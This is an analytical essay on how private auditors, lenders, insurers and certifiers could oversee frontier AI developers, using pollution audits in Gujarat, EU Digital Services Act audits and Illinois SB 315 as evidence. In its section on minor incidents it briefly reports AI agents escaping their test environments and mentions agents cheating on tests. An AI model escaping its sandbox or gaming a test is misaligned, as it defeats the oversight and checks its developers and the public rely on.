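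Lenders' usual worries might even push developers to take more risk. Much of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. The company warns that slow growth could lead it to default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A lender worried about default would watch sales closely and might object if the company delayed a profitable model for more safety tests.

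Press coverage of Anthropic's prospectus mentions no loan or bond with a safety covenant. Such a covenant could, for example, require a developer to tell its lender about serious incidents or to pass an outside audit before it borrowed more. The coverage is weak evidence that no such covenant exists, because loan terms are often private and news articles leave out most of a 335-page document.

Companies that sell computing power have a stake similar to a lender's because they expect many years of payments, and they could in principle make safety a condition of supply. But NDTV Profit notes that the major cloud providers also compete with Anthropic's models, so Anthropic would have good reason to keep their inspectors away from its unreleased work.

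### What shareholders could do

Anthropic's prospectus discusses safety at length, but mainly to warn investors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that 93 of its 335 pages cover risks, including possible lawsuits over harm caused by the company's models. Such disclosure may help investors punish a careless developer, as Johnston argued about polluters. It also protects the company, because investors find it harder to sue over a disclosed danger.

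Shareholders will have little direct control. Mowshowitz reports that a special class of share lets the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that is supposed to oversee it. An ordinary shareholder who thinks Anthropic is taking too much risk may be able to do little except sell.

Many shareholders may want Anthropic to move faster. Its core plan, as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, is to use AI to build better AI, and it says it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Small fines are unlikely to change investors' minds. The largest penalty in Illinois, $3 million, is 0.0002 per cent of the company's $1.5 trillion value. The European Union's maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover. If Anthropic's yearly revenue were double its revenue for the first half of 2026, that fine would be about $1 billion, less than a thousandth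 of the company's value. An order from the European Commission to withdraw a leading model could cost shareholders far more.

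## Does the environmental evidence transfer to frontier AI?

The environmental evidence is a good guide to how auditors of frontier AI developers are likely to behave, but not to how much safer their audits would make AI. An auditor who depends on a client for work faces much the same temptation to be lenient in an AI laboratory as in a chemical plant. But researchers could measure what pollution auditors achieved because there were legal limits, hundreds of similar factories and frequent violations, which have few equivalents in frontier AI.

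| What helped private monitoring of pollution | Does frontier AI have it? |
|---|---|
| A limit that a second auditor can check | Mostly not, but governments or developers could create some |
| Many similar firms | No, and no law can change this |
| Frequent small harms that show up in data | Partly, if developers have to report minor incidents |
| Trained auditors | Very few, but the number could grow |
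| A regulator able to judge a report | The EU has the legal powers; Illinois would have to build the expertise |
| Penalties that matter to the firm | Yes in the EU; in Illinois only for cheap precautions |

### A limit that two people can measure

In Gujarat, backcheckers could take a second reading from the same chimney and compare it with the legal limit. SB 315, the Illinois audit law, sets no limit of this kind. The law firm Akerman compares the law to securities law, because it makes developers disclose and follow their own safety rules without letting the state decide which models are acceptable.

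An auditor can still check some of these rules exactly. If a developer promises to run a particular test before every release, a second auditor can look for the records of that test. Other promises are too vague to check. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) gives the example "we may also solicit external expert input", which a developer satisfies whether or not it asks any experts.

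States or developers could write more measurable rules. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 20 of 100 difficult biology tasks. One auditor reports a score of 15, and a second auditor who repeats the test gets 35. A model's answers vary between runs, but chance typically moves a score in this range by only 4 or 5 tasks. The gap would suggest that the auditors used different methods, or that one of them did the test badly or invented the result. To rule out the first explanation, they would have to agree on a method beforehand, because a better prompt can raise a model's score.

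Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers change their models almost weekly. But they can store an exact copy of the version the auditor tested. In this respect, a backcheck could work better for AI than for a factory, whose emissions may have changed between the two visits.

### Few firms and rare disasters

The Gujarat experiment compared 473 factories, but only six companies signed the White House accord on AI safety. If researchers randomly assigned three of the six to a reformed audit scheme, there would be 20 ways to choose the three. So even if the reform did nothing, those three would all do better than the other three one time in 20 by chance.

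Catastrophes are also too rare to show whether audits work. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and honest audits would halve it. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90 per cent with bad audits and 95 per cent with good ones, so a decade without a disaster would be almost no evidence that the audits were good.

A public body could more easily test whether the auditors tell the truth, since each developer makes many separate claims. If auditors checked 40 claims at each of five developers, the public body could recheck a random 40 of the 200. If 30 per cent of the auditors' findings were false, it would expect to catch about 12 false findings. That would expose a serious problem, but it would not show that fixing the problem made a catastrophe less likely.

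Minor incidents could provide more data, as fuel leaks did for insurers in Michigan. In 2026 several AI agents escaped from their test environments without injuring anyone. In May the Illinois General Assembly amended SB 315 to provide for yearly public totals of critical safety incidents from 2029, but the definition would leave out many escapes like these. Even with wider reporting, fewer minor incidents would not necessarily mean fewer catastrophes. A safeguard that stops agents from cheating on a test may do nothing to stop a terrorist from using a model to design a pathogen.

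### What the fines can outweigh

The largest penalty in Illinois is $3 million, for a repeat violation. The law's revenue threshold is $500 million, so the penalty is at most 0.6 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue. At the pace of the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue would be $32.6 billion a year, and the same penalty would be about 0.009 per cent of that, or 48 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be about $978 million, or 11 days of revenue.

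The table puts the maximum fines into the deterrence condition and shows the highest cost of compliance that each could outweigh on its own.

| Maximum fine | 10% chance of detection | 50% chance of detection | Certain detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation: $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| Illinois, later violation: $3 million | $0.3 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |
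| EU, turnover of $500 million: about $15 million | $1.5 million | $7.5 million | $15 million |
| EU, turnover of $32.6 billion: $978 million | $98 million | $489 million | $978 million |

The Illinois fines could persuade a developer to run a test it had promised. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of computing. If a promised test cost that much, the maximum fine for a first violation would outweigh the savings from skipping it if the chance of detection were at least 40 per cent. An audit could plausibly detect skipped tests that often, because missing test records are easy to notice.

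Delaying a model is much more expensive. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 1 per cent, each week of delay would cost it about $6 million in revenue. No single Illinois fine could outweigh a week's delay, even if detection were certain. The maximum EU fine, with a 50 per cent chance of detection, could outweigh a delay of about 78 weeks.

These figures do not account for multiple violations. Ten could cost a developer up to $28 million in Illinois, although it is unclear how a court would count them. An actual fine may also be far below the maximum.

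Publicity could matter more than the Illinois fines. If a bad audit reduced the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion by 0.1 per cent, its shareholders would lose $1.5 billion, or 500 times the largest Illinois penalty. But US companies that broke environmental law lost little or nothing beyond their legal costs, so a developer might not expect to lose that much.

The May amendment does not let private parties sue over a violation of SB 315 itself, but someone harmed by an AI system could still sue under other law. Such suits add to the expected penalty for a violation mainly when it leads to harm that a victim can trace to the developer.

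The European Commission, unlike the Illinois Attorney General, can order a developer to withdraw a model, which might cost the developer more than any of the fines. The May amendment did bar large developers from operating in Illinois unless they had filed a disclosure statement, similar to the Texas rule that oil producers cannot operate without financial security. But the penalty for not filing was only $1,000 a day, and the statement covered matters such as ownership and contact details, not safety.

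### The EU's audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an outside auditor check every year whether they comply with the Act. Companies' duties under the Act include removing illegal content, protecting children and reducing risks to society. The law firm Cooley compares the Illinois audits to the DSA audits in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

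Large online platforms audited under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) are a closer comparison for frontier AI than factories are, because there are few of them, their software keeps changing and many of their duties are vague. The platforms also choose and pay their auditors. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). The DSA will soon require audits of ChatGPT, a frontier developer's product, because the European Commission added it to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

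The auditors gave most of their clients' services negative reports. Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of the 19 services received one in the first round, in 2024. In the second round, 19 of 23 did, according to KPMG, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

However, a platform can receive a negative report even if it followed most of the rules. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* reports that platforms complied with more than 85 per cent of the requirements on average in the first round. The audit report on Google's app shop, which Google (2025) published, classes partial compliance as negative even where Google had already fixed the fault.

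As the models of collusion imply, auditors may also be more willing to criticise a client when the criticism does the client little harm. A negative DSA audit report obliges the platform to respond to the auditor's recommendations but does not by itself lead to a fine.

By KPMG's count, the share of individual duties with a positive opinion rose from 72 to 79 per cent between the two rounds, and the share with a negative opinion fell from 11 to 6 per cent. The platforms may have improved, but the second round also included four new services, and without random backchecks it is hard to tell better compliance from more lenient auditing.

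### What the platform auditors checked

Many auditors measured the platforms against the platforms' own definitions. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on how to interpret the law. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook took this to mean at least seven infringements in a year. An auditor who accepts this definition can check whether Facebook follows it, but not whether seven is too many. Audits in Illinois will have the same limitation by design.

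*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared first-round audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The DSA bans advertising based on personal profiles when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a child. Meta's auditors treated the age users gave as enough for reasonable certainty. YouTube's auditors wrote that YouTube could tell children from adults with reasonable accuracy, but published no method or figures. Both companies received positive conclusions.

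By contrast, TikTok's auditors admitted that they could not verify every change to its recommendation system, and they gave TikTok a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in which auditors who acknowledge the limits of their evidence reach more negative conclusions than those who make unsupported claims. The researchers could read only the public versions of the reports, though, so the confidential parts may contain better evidence.

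Independent tests can find things that this kind of audit may miss. In research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok explained 34 per cent of the videos it showed to some accounts by saying that the user had commented on similar videos, but those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would have been misled about how its system worked.

X (formerly Twitter) replaced its first auditor, FTI Consulting, after a critical report. FTI was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on how a platform assessed and reduced risks to society. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on this and hired BDO for the second round. BDO gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. X may have had other reasons for the change, and FTI may have found more faults because X had more, not because FTI was stricter. But any auditor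 could conclude that it might lose a client by writing a critical report.

BDO was following guidance from an industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. The stated reason for withholding opinions is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel reports that EY gave no opinion on 14 DSA provisions in its Facebook audit for this reason.

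Here a public investigation led auditors to do less, even though the law still required the audit. This is the opposite of the quantity claim, that public enforcement makes private parties monitor more. An Illinois auditor might likewise withhold an opinion once the Attorney General began to investigate, unless the state made clear that the audit had to continue.

### Did fines follow the audits?

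By early December 2026 the Commission had preliminarily found a breach in 20 cases and had fined three companies, according to *EU-Strafe droht*, a report in the German newspaper inSüdthüringen. The fines appear to rest on the Commission's own investigations, not on the audits.

| Company and date | Fine | Evidence the Commission used | What the company's auditor had reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, December 2025 | €120 million | Internal documents and evidence from civil society groups | Failings in risk management, which the fine did not cover |
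| Temu, May 2026 | €200 million | Test purchases and data from customs and product safety authorities | No published audit by December 2025 |
| AliExpress, July 2026 | €550 million | The Commission's own tests of the platform, among other evidence | No opinion on the relevant duties in the first round |

*The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) describes the evidence against X, and *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the evidence against Temu. In the Temu case, an independent organisation bought products for the Commission and found that a very high percentage of the phone chargers it tested failed basic safety standards. Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures* describes the decision that AliExpress had failed in its duties to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products. AliExpress's auditor had declined to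 give an opinion on the same duties.

The audits may still have helped the Commission decide where to look, but in the published accounts of these cases they are not credited with finding the violations. So a maximum fine of 6 per cent of turnover, twice the ceiling in the AI Act, has not been enough to make the audits an important source of evidence.

Enforcement has created demand for at least one new audit. In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct its violations and gave the company four months to carry it out. An independent auditor must check the result, according to Fakti.bg's *Temu does not adequately check the safety of goods*. This auditor will have a narrower task than a yearly DSA auditor, and the regulator already knows what went wrong. AI regulators could likewise order an audit after an incident, but for a catastrophe that would be too late.

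### A profession that does not yet exist

Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but nobody has written such standards for the safety of frontier models. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) write that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". Large accounting firms know how to check whether a company follows a set of rules, but they lack expertise in frontier models. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, but they usually test models instead of certifying that companies comply.

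Malackowski and Malackowski support the law and run a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit if the profession grew. They suggest that SB 315 rules out evaluators that have research relationships with developers. The ban in the May amendment covers only financial interests, which a research relationship need not involve. It is less clear how the ban would apply to an evaluator that accepts free computing credit.

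The trade association NetChoice (2026) used the shortage to argue against the bill. In its view, neither the auditors nor the standards they would apply exist, yet a developer that did not hire an auditor would risk a fine of up to $3 million. It asked legislators to drop the audits, or at least to delay them until a study had shown they were feasible.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers this a weak argument. The audits do not begin until 2028, and the law gives people a reason to train as auditors and write standards. The task is also fairly modest, since an auditor has to check whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether a model is safe.

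This reply has some historical support. Malackowski and Malackowski point out that the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 helped build the modern auditing profession. Companies regulated under the DSA also found auditors in time, even though nobody had audited compliance with its duties before. But most were accounting firms, which used a general standard for checking non-financial information. Solarova and colleagues argue that financial auditing methods suit systems that change little from month to month, but cannot show how constantly changing software behaves between checks.

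Illinois may therefore find enough auditors by 2028 but get audits that mostly check paperwork. Technical standards would reduce this risk, and California has to publish criteria for AI auditors by May 2027. Illinois could use those criteria, or its emergency management agency could issue guidance on what an adequate audit should include, as the NYU centre suggests.

That agency would also need people who could tell a thorough report from a superficial one, for instance by judging whether a test of biological knowledge was hard enough. It could pay for them because the May amendment let it charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, and a handful of experts would cost very little compared with these companies' revenue. Recruiting them may be harder, since developers are looking for the same people.

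### Other ways to organise the checks

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, propose a larger role for private companies. A government would set the goals of regulation and license private regulators. AI developers would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find better or cheaper ways to meet the government's goals. Clark and Hadfield argue that governments lack the money and technical staff to keep up with AI, while a market could attract both. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, and Hadfield was affiliated with it.

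Under this design, unlike SB 315, the government would set the standard that developers must meet. But developers could still choose the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge the danger of collusion and cite credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as warnings. They find more hopeful lessons in the private certification of medical devices and in the regulation of lawyers in the United Kingdom.

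A government could respond to leniency by withdrawing the licence of any regulator whose clients did badly. That might work for Clark and Hadfield's main example, attacks on the AI in commercial drones, if such attacks caused enough accidents to count. It would work less well for catastrophes, because a strict regulator and a lenient one could both have a clean record for decades.

Ball proposes a voluntary scheme instead. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Certified developers could not be sued for harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that several competing bodies could try different methods.

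An invented example shows why this might work and how it could fail. Suppose a developer's customers are likely to cause harm worth 100, but victims recover only half of it in court. Precautions that cost 40 would reduce the harm from 100 to 40.

| | Cost of precautions | Harm to victims | Damages the developer pays | Total cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate, no precautions | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
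| No certificate, precautions | 40 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Certificate from a strict body | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Certificate from a lenient body | 5 | 100 | 0 | 5 |

Without a certificate, the developer saves 10 by taking no precautions. With a strict certifier, the developer takes them, because protection from lawsuits is worth more to it than the precautions cost. But the developer would prefer the lenient certifier, which leaves the victims with all the harm and no compensation. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and the government would oversee the certifiers. The scheme therefore needs a capable public authority, as well as courts that make lawsuits expensive enough for developers to want protection.

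Ball's scheme could also weaken monitoring by insurers, who have less reason to inspect a developer that nobody can sue for misuse. California's SB 813 gives developers much less protection, since it only makes an audit relevant evidence.

A public body could instead assign auditors to developers and pay them from a fee on the industry, as the reformed scheme in Gujarat did. A strict auditor would then not risk losing the client, as FTI lost X. This design has the best evidence behind it, although that evidence comes from factories. The obvious objection is that there are too few qualified auditors to choose from at random. But if only four firms can do the work and two of them already have business with a developer, assigning one of the other two at random would still prevent the developer from picking the more lenient one.

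Developers may also object to showing their secrets to an auditor they did not choose, but the security rules that SB 315 already allows would work just as well with an assigned auditor. A public body might choose badly, for instance by always hiring the cheapest firm. Gujarat avoided this by setting a flat fee high enough to cover a proper audit.

A government could also evaluate the models itself, as the UK AI Security Institute does by agreement with developers and the European Commission can do by law. The DSA cases offer this approach some support, because in two of the three the Commission relied on tests it had carried out or ordered. Public evaluators do not need to please a client, and their findings go directly to the authority that can act on them.

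Critics doubt that governments can do this well. Clark and Hadfield note that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion. But testing a product costs less than inventing it, and the Temu case shows that a regulator can hire outside experts for a particular task.

Delay is a more serious problem. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and took two years to impose a fine. A developer might replace a dangerous model several times in that time, so a public evaluator would need the power to restrict a model while a case was still open.
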